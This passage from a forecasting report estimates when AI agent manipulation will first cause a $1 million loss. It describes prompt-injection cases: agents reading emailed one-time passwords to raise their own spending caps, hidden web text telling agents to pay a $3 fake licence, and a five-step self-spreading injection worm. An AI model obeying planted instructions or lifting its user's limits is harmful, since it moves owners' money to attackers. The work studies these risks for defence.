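The trend has continued since July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most resistant so far on the outside benchmark, which implies a rate below Opus 5's 2.0% if the benchmark stayed the same. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that 2.87% of indirect attacks on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol succeeded in October, compared with 0.01% of direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. If OpenAI used comparable tests for both models, the indirect rate is only a modest improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77%.

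Google's newest models appear to be very resistant to known attacks. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that less than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. It also reports that groups of cooperating attacker agents still find successful attacks on strong models.

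That pattern has occurred before. Kurakin and colleagues report that by mid-2025, models had stopped falling for the standard fixed attacks. That autumn, another team tested twelve defences and let its attackers adapt to each one, which raised their success rate from nearly zero to over 90%. A rate near zero may mean that the model is safe, or that the test has become too easy for it. Only new attacks can show which is true, so a forecaster should give more weight to tests in which the attacker could adapt.

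Willison describes an informal public challenge in which adaptive attackers emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it leak a secret. None of the roughly 6,000 attempts succeeded. At the 0.5% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 in the competition, about 30 would have. The newer model and the task probably each explain part of the difference. The owner's standing instructions explicitly forbade the assistant to reveal secrets or run commands because of anything in an email. A payment agent can't have an equally simple rule, because its job is to pay people who send invoices.

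Published results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The GPT-6 Sol and Mythos 5.1 results were only about a month or two old when these newer models came out.

### Tests involving money

Few tests look directly at financial controls. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports one by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale University. Of the ten leading models tested, nine bypassed the user's policies and lifted spending caps when they could read one-time passwords sent to the user's email.

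A one-time password is a short code used to confirm that an account's owner has approved a change. The service emails the code on the assumption that only the owner reads the inbox. An agent that manages the inbox can request a higher cap, open the email, and enter the code itself. The result looks like a normal approval to the service, although no person took part.

Because the figure counts models rather than attempts, it doesn't give the chance that any one attack would work. It also shows a weakness in spending caps, which limit a thief only if the agent can't raise them. Owners can easily fix this by having the verification code sent to a device the agent can't access. But reading email is one of the most common uses of an assistant, and many services still email their codes, so some owners will create this weakness without noticing.

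Trading agents can lose money without sending any to the attacker. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave such agents $5,000 in simulated money and replayed one month of real prices for about 100 large American stocks. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81% without interference and 0.89% when the researchers injected altered prompts.

The agent finished with about $5,045 instead of $5,391. It still made a profit, so the $346 difference would not count as a loss under a definition limited to money the agent sent away or spent. A proportional difference would reach $1 million on a portfolio of about $14.5 million.

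The form of the attack matters more than its size. Yan and colleagues edited the agent's decision prompt to reverse signals about which way prices were likely to move. An outsider who can only plant text in a news article can't make that change. Someone who can edit the prompt already has access to the system, as the intruder in AIXBT's control panel did, and could probably cause a larger loss more simply.

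Another of their experiments is closer to what an outsider could do. The same agent earned 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% when the researchers added coordinated fake stories. Because these stories contained no commands and misled the agent as they might have misled a human trader, training a model to ignore planted instructions would not necessarily help.

A second type of agent, which follows fixed steps, earned 5.83% with the fake news. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to its design rather than to any ability to recognise false stories. It kept only 27% of its capital invested on average, so a bad decision put less money at risk. However, they compare its return with the other agent's return without fake news. They don't compare it with the second agent's own return without fake news, so the effect of the fake news on that agent is unclear.

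These results cover a single month, with no trading fees and prices that didn't react to the agent's orders. A real attacker would also need a way to profit, for example by owning a stock before the agent buys it. That requires money and leaves a trail of trades, so manipulating a trading agent is a less attractive way to steal than redirecting a payment. It could still cause the victim a large loss, even if the attacker gains little.

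### From a success rate to a loss

A test supplies the first of the five links, because the researchers place the text where the agent will read it, and then measures the second. The scenario usually gives the agent the authority the harmful action needs, and rarely includes a bank that might question or recall a payment. Even a 20% success rate within 15 attempts therefore doesn't mean a 20% chance of losing money. Dziemian argues that a 0.5% rate is still serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. That is true if many of those inputs are attacks, but the rate applies only to attacks, and most invoices and emails are harmless.

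Total losses also depend on how often attackers try and how much each success yields:

expected loss = number of attacks × success rate × average amount taken

Total losses could rise even as a smaller share of attacks succeeds. Suppose that in one year thieves make 10,000 attempts, 2% succeed and the average theft is $5,000, for an expected total of $1 million. A few years later the success rate has fallen to 0.5%, but there are 100,000 attempts and the average theft is $20,000, so the expected total is $10 million. These figures are invented, but the direction is plausible, because AI can write attack texts cheaply and better test results could lead companies to trust agents with larger sums.

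Lower success rates protect people with little to steal. If an attempt costs a thief $1 and succeeds 0.2% of the time, each success costs $500 on average, so accounts holding less than that are not worth attacking. An account holding $1 million would remain worth attacking even if the rate fell to 0.001%, since each success would then cost $100,000 on average. Better models should therefore reduce small thefts first. The remaining thefts would tend to be larger, so a long period with few thefts would be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

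Attempts on agents may also stay rare, and losses low, for as long as criminals find it easier to send forged emails to employees.

The date of the first $1 million loss depends on manipulation attempts against agents that can move at least that much, alone or together. If there are 1,000 such attempts, each with an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one agent obeys the attacker is about 86%. Halving the success rate to 0.1% lowers this to 63%, and cutting the number of attempts to 100 at the original rate lowers it to 18%. In each case, checks and recoveries would further reduce the chance of an actual loss.

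## Agents in use: money at risk and attacker activity

The chance of a $1 million loss depends on how many agents can move that much money and how often thieves try to manipulate them. Laboratory tests can't measure either, but evidence from systems in use suggests that both were still small in late 2026. The tiny automated payments on public blockchains that might come from AI agents total well under $1 million a month. Google and the security company Zscaler both found text aimed at agents on live websites, but neither reported a victim who lost money to it. However, agents can send much more than they normally do, and outsiders can rarely see the maximum.

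### How adoption grows

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people adopt at first, growth speeds up as early users show others that the technology works, and it slows once most of the people who will ever adopt have done so. The usual formula is the logistic function:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here A(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, K is the ceiling, m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r sets the speed. The ratio of people who have adopted to people who will adopt later grows by the same factor in every period.

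The Census Bureau's survey put business use of AI in the United States at 19.8% in early May 2026 (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*) and 25.0% about six months later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The ratio of businesses that use AI to those that don't therefore rose from 19.8/80.2, or 0.247, to 25/75, or 0.333, a factor of 1.35. Assuming that every business will eventually use AI and that the ratio grows by the same factor over the next six months, it would reach 0.45, or 31% adoption. Businesses expect 28.2%, but their last six-month forecast was 2.3 percentage points too low.

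Now suppose that half of all businesses will never use AI, so the ceiling is 50%. The same two figures then give a different curve:

| Forecast | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| In six months | 31% | 30% |
| In three years | 67% | 46% |

The two curves are almost identical for the next six months but far apart after three years. The ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data, so a forecaster can extrapolate agent use a few months ahead with some confidence, but not to 2030.

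### From AI users to agents that can pay

Most people who use AI have not given it any money to spend. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* found that 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026, but this includes anyone who asked a chatbot a question. This forecast depends on how many agents have payment authority, which is a much smaller number.

| Measure | Share | Date |
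|---|---|---|
| US adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 60.8% | August 2026 |
| US businesses that use AI | 25.0% | Late 2026 |
| Organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion that are scaling agents | 40% | May to June 2026 |
| Smaller organisations that are scaling agents | 22% | May to June 2026 |
| Large US goods companies that fully allow AI to act on its own | 0% | May 2026 |

The figures on scaling agents come from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). The share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% a year earlier to 40%, while the share of smaller ones stayed about the same. The 40% is higher than the Census Bureau's figure of 25% for businesses using AI at all because the two surveys ask different populations. McKinsey questioned 1,719 people around the world, over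 a third of them at companies with revenue above $1 billion. The Census Bureau surveys all kinds of American employers, including shops with two employees, and asks only about the previous two weeks. AI use is 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, according to a chart of the Census data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

A low response rate also weakens the Census figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of only about 10% during the months when the survey included detailed AI questions. It also reports that sourcing, which includes buying from suppliers, was among the business functions least likely to use AI, while sales and marketing was the most likely.

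McKinsey defines an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. This includes agents that fix software or answer requests for technical help. Survey respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, so a company can scale agents widely without letting any of them make a payment.

The last row of the table comes closest to measuring authority. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a survey of 60 technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction companies let agents look up information but not act on it. Only 5% of retailers, probably a single company, let an agent carry out actions, and only with a person's approval. None of the companies fully allowed AI to act on its own.

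A result of zero in a sample of 60 is still consistent with a true share of up to about 5%. The survey also left out banks, technology companies and crypto firms, where agents with payment authority are more likely. Even so, it is good evidence that big companies in ordinary trades had not handed their payments to agents by mid-2026. This may change, since wholesalers were the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as their goal for the next five years.

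Consumers may adopt agents faster. PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) reports that consumer agents are gaining access to inboxes, browsers and payment accounts, and discusses Meta's Muse, which launched on 8 September. An agent with access to an inbox and a payment account could read the one-time passwords meant to stop it from raising its own spending limit. Most consumers keep little money in such accounts, so a large loss would require an attack that works on thousands of accounts.

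Total exposure is the number of agents with payment authority multiplied by the average amount each can move. The logistic curve may describe the number of agents fairly well, but it describes the average amount poorly because a company can raise one agent's limit from $1,000 to $1 million in an afternoon.

### Payments that agents already make

Card networks have so far published more about their preparations for agent payments than about the payments themselves. Visa has nearly 50 AI partners in production and expects that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026), but the number of partners does not measure how much money their agents can spend. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa sees promise in payments between businesses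 but that transactions by agents remain limited. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes Mastercard's plan for agents to pay with tokenised cards, which replace the real card number with a stand-in.

Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, compares four technical standards for agent payments:

- Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a payment system verify that the user authorised an agent's purchase.
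- ACP, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, lets people buy things inside a conversation with an AI assistant.
- MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, handles payments between programs.
- x402 makes payment part of a web request. A program asks a server for something, the server replies with a price, and the program sends the request again with a signed payment. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain.

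Only x402 has a total volume that outsiders can read directly from public blockchains. According to Visa, which contributed to MPP, the protocol handled about $25,000 in the first few weeks after its March 2026 launch.

Estimates of x402 payments differ widely because any program can use the protocol, with or without a language model. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts every payment with the type of signature that x402 uses. Almost 90% of that money went through a single contract that moves tokens between blockchains. Hodge counts only payments through known x402 facilitators, then removes wallets that pay themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

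| Estimate | Period | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Bitquery, all payments with this type of signature on five blockchains | August 2026 | $2.59 billion |
| Bitquery, without the one large contract | August 2026 | $317 million |
| Hodge, all payments through known facilitators on three blockchains | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million |
| Hodge, likely commerce | May 2025 to September 2026 | $25.6 million |
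| Hodge, likely commerce by AI agents | May 2025 to September 2026 | $150,000 to $1.9 million |

The lowest estimate of agent spending, about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, depends on a guess about how agents behave. A blockchain does not record whether a language model or a simple script made a payment, so Hodge looked for payers whose amounts varied, assuming that an agent shops around while a script buys the same thing repeatedly. For this strict estimate, payers also had to stay active for months and either deal with several sellers or appear in a public register of agents. Hodge acknowledges that this may miss agents that do one job for one price.

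Bitquery uses a looser definition and treats nearly all very small automated payments as the work of agents. It puts their August total at about $57,000, but says in one place that this covers two blockchains, Base and Polygon, and in another that it covers only Polygon. The figure probably covers only Polygon, because one wallet on Base made 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents each in 52 days, which comes to about $92,000, or $55,000 a month. The total for both blockchains is therefore probably a little over $100,000.

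All the payments in that wallet's stream went to one address, and no person approved them. A thief who redirected such a stream would need about a year and a half to collect $1 million. Small payments between programs are therefore an unlikely source of the first large loss, although Hodge warns that they are hard to monitor. Each payment is too small to trigger an alarm based on value, and there are too many for an alarm based on number to be useful.

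Promotional figures for agent payments have shrunk whenever someone checked them. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares a reported $24 million of x402 payments in 30 days with the $3 million visible on blockchains, or $1.6 million after excluding wallets trading with themselves. The firm invests in crypto companies and would gain from a higher number, which makes the low one more believable. Growth has also been uneven. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, adjusted x402 volume peaked at $5.15 million in November 2025 and then fell 77%, although the number of transactions recovered by May 2026.

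Projections are much larger. Vaughn (2026), in *Visa's $4T Bet*, links Visa's July earnings call to $3 trillion to $5 trillion of potential agent commerce. The article was apparently written by an AI, so it is weak evidence of what Visa itself predicted. Even the lower figure is more than 50,000 times the total Hodge counted in 16 months. The projection is also unsuitable as an estimate of exposure, because it describes a possible market that may include purchases a person approves one by one.

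Visa distinguishes purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, from tiny payments between programs. Purchases for people involve larger sums and mostly use ordinary card networks, but there is little public data on them. Most of the public data therefore covers the tiny payments, which are less likely to cause a large loss.

### Money held and money spent

The money at risk depends on how much an agent could send if an attacker controlled it, which may be far more than it normally spends. Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens worth about $250,000 in one transfer. No one could have predicted a transfer of that size from payment volumes, because it was over 20 times what all the agents in Hodge's count spend in a month.

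Anyone can look up a crypto wallet's balance, but nothing on a blockchain marks a wallet as belonging to an AI agent. Owners can declare this in public registers, though Hodge notes that most don't. There is therefore no reliable total for the funds that crypto agents hold. Past thefts and accidents show that single agents have controlled sums in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, within a factor of ten of the lowest loss threshold. Some agents that have had no such losses may hold much more.

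### Limits, mandates and approvals

A spending limit is the simplest way to cap the money at risk, as long as the agent can't raise it. A signed mandate is more specific. In AP2, which Google gave to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body, in April 2026, a mandate defines what an agent may do, under which conditions and within what limits. It is cryptographically signed, so any change to the text invalidates the signature. If a user signs a mandate to spend up to $200 at one named shop, an attacker who manipulates the agent can make it buy the wrong item but can't send the money elsewhere.

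A company that pays many suppliers needs a broader mandate. A mandate that covers "any supplier's invoice up to $50,000" would also cover a fraudulent invoice for $49,000, and the signature would still be valid. The mandate protects the company only to the extent that its terms are narrow, and narrow terms take work to write and update.

Human approval costs more relative to the value of a small payment than a large one. CryptoSlate estimates that each confirmation costs $0.03 to $0.10 if the person's time is worth $25 an hour, which implies about 4 to 14 seconds per confirmation. That is three to ten times the price of a one-cent purchase, while even a ten-minute check of a $50,000 invoice would cost only about $4. Companies therefore have good reason to remove approvals from tiny payments first, but little reason to remove them from payments that could each cause a large loss.

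Checking every payment is difficult for a company that receives 5,000 invoices a month. Spending ten minutes on each would take over 800 hours and cost about $21,000. Many companies will probably require human approval only for payments above a set amount. An attacker can stay below that amount, as email fraudsters do when they match a company's normal payments. If the threshold is $10,000, stealing $1 million takes just over 100 payments. A company that monitors payments to new accounts should easily notice that many.

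x402 has no built-in place for approval. Hodge points out that the agent signs and the facilitator submits the payment, with no review or hold in between, so the owner has to add such checks to the agent's own wallet. Some sellers on Base use a contract that holds the buyer's money until the sale is complete. By Bitquery's figures it handled about $7 million in August, roughly a fifth of the money that moved on that blockchain through this type of payment.

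Visa also notes that it isn't clear who would be responsible if a malicious prompt redirected an agent's spending. It could be the user, the company that ran the agent, the model's developer or the merchant. Card dispute rules assume that one person placed one clear order. Until courts or regulators settle who is responsible, cautious companies have another reason to keep spending limits low.

### Planted text on the open web

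Google searched the public web for prompt injections to find out what real attackers were trying to do. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages, and filtered the pages in three steps:

1. Software searched for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI".
2. Google's Gemini model judged whether the text belonged to the page's subject or looked out of place.
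3. People reviewed the remaining cases.

The filtering was needed because most matches came from articles about prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the tone of the AI's replies. Some site owners gave harmless guidance to AI tools that summarise their pages, and others tried to make assistants recommend their business. A few tried to keep AI tools away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

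A small number of injections were malicious. Some tried to steal data, and others told an agent to delete all the files on its user's computer. Google considered them simple and unlikely to work, and found no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. None of its categories covers theft of money, and it reported no victims.

Google reported that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, the number would triple in a year. Google did not publish the underlying count, so the rise may not reflect a trend. An increase from 25 cases to 33, for example, could easily be chance.

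The scan also missed the places where a costly attack is most likely. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and the attacker who stole from Grok's wallet used posts on X. Common Crawl also contains no private emails or invoices, which are the obvious route to a company's payment agent. A search for familiar phrases will miss an attacker who avoids them. The 32% rise is reasonable evidence of growing interest, but it doesn't show how many attempts were made against agents that hold money.

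Forcepoint, a security company, ran a similar search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same injection templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. That is plausible, but the same templates would also appear if one person copied text between sites or several people copied the same public example.

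### A $3 licence for a fake library

Zscaler found the clearest known attempts to make agents pay, and its report describes two campaigns. In one, the attacker built websites that looked like documentation for software tools and filled them with keywords to rank highly in searches. One site advertised a Python library called requests-secure-v2. An agent looking for help with the library would find hidden instructions to fix an error by buying a developer licence for $3, by card or with about 0.0012 ETH. The attacker put these instructions far outside the visible part of the page and repeated the offer in the structured data that search engines read. Anyone who paid in crypto received a fake access key.

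Zscaler tested the site on an agent that could browse and pay, with fake money and no spending limit. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of 26 models: two older Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the widely used models refused, but the attack doesn't have to work on most models to succeed.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking crypto investments. The attackers hid text on the fake site instructing AI models to treat it as the official one and rank it first in searches. No model accepted the fake site as official when the researchers also supplied the real one. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake when it was supplied with other web pages, and another accepted it when it was supplied alone. The fake site contained no payment instructions, so Zscaler tested only whether models would trust it. A user who followed such a recommendation could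 still lose money, but the agent would have misled the user rather than sent the money itself.

*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that these campaigns resulted in financial losses. Zscaler's report does not support this. It identifies no victim, and the only payments it attributes to manipulated agents are those in Zscaler's own test. The attacker's crypto wallet had received real money, but in larger amounts than the scam requested, and Zscaler suggests that these may have come from earlier attacks. The AI model that wrote the entry most likely reported the test payments, or the intended harm, as real losses. A forecast that relied on this entry would count a loss for which there is no evidence.

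At $3 per payment, this scam would need over 333,000 payments to take $1 million. If 4 in 26 agents paid, as in Zscaler's test, that would require about 2.2 million visits by agents with payment authority and no effective limit. The attacker presumably chose a low price to avoid limits and approvals. The same method would be more dangerous with a higher price, aimed at agents that buy expensive software or services for companies.

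Evidence that criminals sell ready-made tools for such attacks is still indirect. The attacker behind the licence scam had ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, each linked to a similar website, which suggests some automation. Google found one elaborate injection that apparently came from commercial software for improving search rankings, so marketers may have had such tools before criminals did. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to cut their costs.

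### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that tends to change before large losses appear. The table lists six candidates. The lead times are rough judgements based on the older attack types.

| Indicator | Source | Updates | Likely lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest verified loss so far | AI Incident Database, checked against victims' statements | After each incident | Months to years, sometimes none | Companies can keep losses secret |
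| Exposure | Hodge and Bitquery for blockchains, Tinkoff and colleagues for companies | Blockchain data continuously, company survey yearly | Weeks to decades | Limits and balances are mostly hidden |
| Attack success rate | AI developers' system cards and Gray Swan's tests | With major model releases | Unclear | Results depend on the attacks used, and owners keep old models |
| Criminal tools for sale | Security companies' reports | Irregularly | Perhaps months | Sellers exaggerate, and skilled thieves may not need them |
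| Insurance exclusions and prices | Policy wording filed with US state regulators, and insurance brokers' price reports | Wording irregularly, prices at yearly renewals | Probably none | Insurers also react to general worry about AI |
| Agent fraud in official statistics | The FBI's annual internet crime report | Yearly | None | Victims may not know that an agent was manipulated |

Crime and cyber insurance policies seem a promising source of evidence because a company whose agent paid a thief would claim under them, and insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. A new exclusion for manipulated agents in these policies, or a separate price for covering them, would be a more relevant signal than the optional exclusions for generative AI that Verisk introduced in January 2026. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made those exclusions for general liability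 policies, which cover harm to other people.

The insurance industry's response might come after the losses. Insurers were still arguing over what their policy wording meant years after the first large email frauds. The software company Medidata lost about $4.8 million to an email fraud in 2014, and its insurer refused to pay. An American appeals court decided only in 2018 that the policy's computer fraud cover applied.

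Official statistics were also slow to track email payment fraud. The FBI's running total starts in October 2013, about three years after the first complaints and in the same year that Google sent money to a fake supplier. The FBI's new category for AI-related complaints combines every use of AI in fraud, so it would not show a rise in agent manipulation. The FBI would probably add a separate category only after many victims had reported such losses.

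Smaller losses gave some warning of large ones, but not reliably. Minor cases came years before the CardSystems theft and months before the first large loss attributed to a synthetic voice, but none came before the loss at The DAO. Small email frauds came before the fraud against Google, but the FBI didn't publicly warn about them until after that fraud had begun.

Attack success rates and the availability of criminal tools have been weaker predictors of large losses. SQL injection worked every time on an unprotected web form, yet the first documented $1 million loss took about six years, so an attack's effectiveness alone is little help in predicting when a large loss will occur. The market for stolen card numbers grew before the Heartland theft, but Rimasauskas needed no such market because Google and Facebook sent him the money directly. Someone who redirects an agent's payments would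 also receive the money directly, so an absence of tools for sale would not be very reassuring.

Exposure is the only one of the six that always rose before the first large loss. But the lead time ranged from under three weeks for The DAO to decades for email fraud, so high exposure shows that a large loss is possible but not when it will happen.

The forecast should rise if evidence appears that a single attack on an agent could now take more than $1 million. Examples include an agent's crypto wallet with a seven-figure balance, a bank raising the limits on its payment agents, and a repeat of the PYMNTS survey finding that some companies now let AI act on its own. The increase should be smaller than the older cases suggest, because all of those ended in large losses.

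## Expert polls, prediction markets and published predictions

No one appears to have published a probability for the first large loss from agent manipulation, but experts and traders have made predictions about similar events, and some of these can now be checked. Most researchers who answered a poll in 2025 named malicious code or data theft as the worst outcome they expected that year, and few named stolen money. The public record is consistent with their answers. Warnings of an imminent disaster have repeatedly come too early. Prediction market traders put the chance of several kinds of AI disaster in 2026 at 20% to 25%, but few people traded, and the rules mostly exclude manipulation by outsiders or are unclear about it.

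### The ICLR poll

For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked 22 researchers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, what was the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection in 2025. Most of the people Jagielski met there worked in or near security and privacy. Nine of the 22 worked at Google, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI, and 12 worked at universities.

| Expected outcome | People |
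|---|---|
| Malicious code | 12 |
| Data theft | 11 |
| Influence on people's opinions or purchases | 5 |
| Little harm | 5 |
| Theft of money | 3 |
| Self-driving cars | 1 |

The lists of names differ from the first two totals by one person each. People could give several answers, and Nikola Jovanović of ETH Zurich appears under code, data, money and little harm. The poll doesn't imply a 3 in 22 chance of stolen money, both because of these multiple answers and because someone could have thought such a theft likely but considered another outcome worse.

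Jagielski worried most about code, because people already trusted coding agents to install software and download files. Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University described a project whose introductory file tells the agent to install a component with a known flaw. A few people thought this risk was overstated, since most coding agents work on files their owners already trust. The catalogue by Wang and colleagues includes far more coding agents than payment agents, which fits the majority view, though it covers accidents as well as manipulation.

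The people who named financial loss were thinking of automated trading and of agents that browse the web for a user. As Jagielski understood it, some trading firms let models react to news too quickly for a person to check. A story in which a hedge fund loses $47 million to planted news articles closely matches this fear, which may be why people repeat it without a source.

Three researchers made more specific claims:

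- Zhang guessed that damage would stay below $10 million by the end of 2025, because people would not give agents broad enough access. No verified theft by manipulation that year came anywhere near this amount. The guess would be wrong if the hedge fund story or the supposed $12 million loss at JPMorgan were true, or if large losses stayed secret.
- Juliette Pluto of Google DeepMind predicted that no real indirect injection would make the news in two major publications, such as the New York Times and the Washington Post. This was probably right, since Willison wrote in January 2026 that no headline-grabbing attack had happened yet. Settling it properly would take a search of newspaper archives and a decision about which publications are major.
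- Javier Rando of ETH Zurich argued that attackers had more profitable methods that took less effort, and that prompt injection was slow and gave them little sign of success. Ordinary email payment fraud was far more lucrative in 2025, so this was a good description of that year.

Rando's argument is weaker for 2026, because criminals were by then running websites meant to make agents pay, and attackers can use AI to write and test manipulative text. The point about feedback also depends on the target. Someone who hides text in an invoice usually learns nothing when the attack fails, but the thief who robbed Grok's wallet could read Grok's reply on X and see the transfer on the blockchain.

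Some people in the poll expected models' own mistakes to do more harm than prompt injection. This prediction has held up best, since most of the harmful real-world incidents in the same catalogue had no attacker.

Jagielski remembered only one person mentioning defences. This may be because the worst outcome will happen on a badly defended system, so a strong defence in one product hardly changes the answer. The same applies to the first large loss, which depends more on the weakest agent that controls enough money than on how well the average agent resists attack.

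### Willison's "Challenger disaster"

Willison was one of several people who came up with the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *Why AI systems might never be secure*, published in September 2025, Willison (2025) shared an Economist article that quoted him as saying "we’ve not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". He thought an expensive attack was only a matter of time, and feared that people might not take the risk seriously until one happened. More than a year later, there is still no verified theft of that size.

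The article identifies the cause as a "lethal trifecta" of abilities in one agent: reading private data, reading text from outsiders and sending information out. An attacker can steal money through an agent that only reads outsiders' text and makes payments, even if it has no access to anything confidential.

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after managers had grown used to a fault that earlier flights had survived. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance, and Willison credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with applying the idea to AI. Many programmers, including Willison, let coding agents do almost anything on their computers, and the practice seems safer each time nothing goes wrong.

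That feeling is misleading. Suppose each session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster. A programmer who runs 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, and may conclude that the precautions were unnecessary. But among 100,000 such programmers, about 9,500 would have at least one.

The same calculation can also be used against Willison. If millions of sessions have passed without a known disaster, the average risk so far must be very low, even though any one programmer can learn little from personal experience. But that risk could change, because unlike the shuttle's physical fault, it depends on whether anyone is trying to attack coding agents. A quiet period may only mean that criminals were busy elsewhere, as Rando expected.

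Willison admits that every six months he has predicted a headline-grabbing attack, and that he has been wrong each time. He gave no probabilities. If he had made six such forecasts at 50% each (both figures are invented), and 50% was the true chance, the probability of six misses in a row would have been under 2%. A run like that would suggest the true chance in each half-year was well below 50%.

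The latest prediction expires in early January 2027. Lenny's Newsletter lists the same warning among the topics of a 2026 podcast interview with Willison. The prediction will probably be wrong too, because few prompt injections are known to have harmed real users or companies. Even a real disaster could be hard to classify. In August, Willison accepted a reader's correction that an exploit he had written about was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed instructions from the website.

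His worst case is an injection that infects programmers' computers and adds itself to the software packages they publish. That could cost far more than $1 million, but mostly in consequential losses.

### Miessler's prompt injection worm

The security writer Daniel Miessler also expects an attack that spreads by itself, but through email and messages. Miessler (2026), in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, sets out how it could happen in late 2026 or early 2027:

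1. Openly available models become as capable as GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, so attackers have a strong model without restrictions.
2. An attacker has already collected email addresses, web forms and other places that accept text from strangers.
3. The attacker waits until enough people have AI reading their messages.
4. The attacker writes injections that defenders have never seen and that work on the leading models.
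5. Each infected agent sends its user's data to the attacker, then forwards the injection to the user's contacts.

The third step is the most interesting for a forecast, because a worm behaves like an infectious disease. It grows only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average:

new infections per agent = contacts × share with a suitable agent × success rate

Suppose an infected agent writes to 100 contacts, 20% of them have an agent that can read and send email without approval, and the injection works on 2% of those agents. Each infection then leads to 0.4 new ones, and the outbreak soon dies out. If that 20% rises to 60%, each infection leads to 1.2 new ones and the outbreak grows. These figures are invented, but they show how a gradual rise in adoption could suddenly make outbreaks grow instead of dying out. Small outbreaks that die out would be a useful warning of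 larger ones.

Gray Swan's competition offers some support for the fourth step, because attacks that worked on one strong model often worked on others. But the scenario requires every step to succeed, and email providers could block a message that thousands of accounts suddenly began to forward. Miessler, who has warned since 2023 about agents with too much authority, gives no probability.

The attack would also have to lead to a financial loss. Miessler describes a loud version, in which the attacker releases all the stolen data at once, and a quiet one, in which the attacker uses stolen passwords unnoticed for months. People would start changing their passwords within hours of a loud attack, so the quiet version is better suited to theft. It would also be harder to trace to a manipulated agent. The clearest way for a worm to cause a direct loss would be to make each agent pay the attacker,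 and the small thefts would together count as one loss.

### The nearest market questions

No known question on the forecasting sites Manifold or Metaculus covers the first loss above a stated amount from AI agent manipulation. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions written by users, and the price of a "yes" bet serves as the traders' estimate of the probability. Metaculus collects probabilities without betting.

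The closest prediction market is Manifold's *Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack* (2025). An agent would count if it gave away a password or lost any amount of money against its user's wishes. The market's creator was still discussing the rules with traders after betting opened.

Manifold's market *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million in damage in 2026 and excludes misuse by humans, which probably rules out manipulation by an outsider. But its AI-written description defines loss of control to include a system operating in ways its developers did not intend, as a manipulated agent does. Traders could therefore reasonably disagree about whether manipulation counts.

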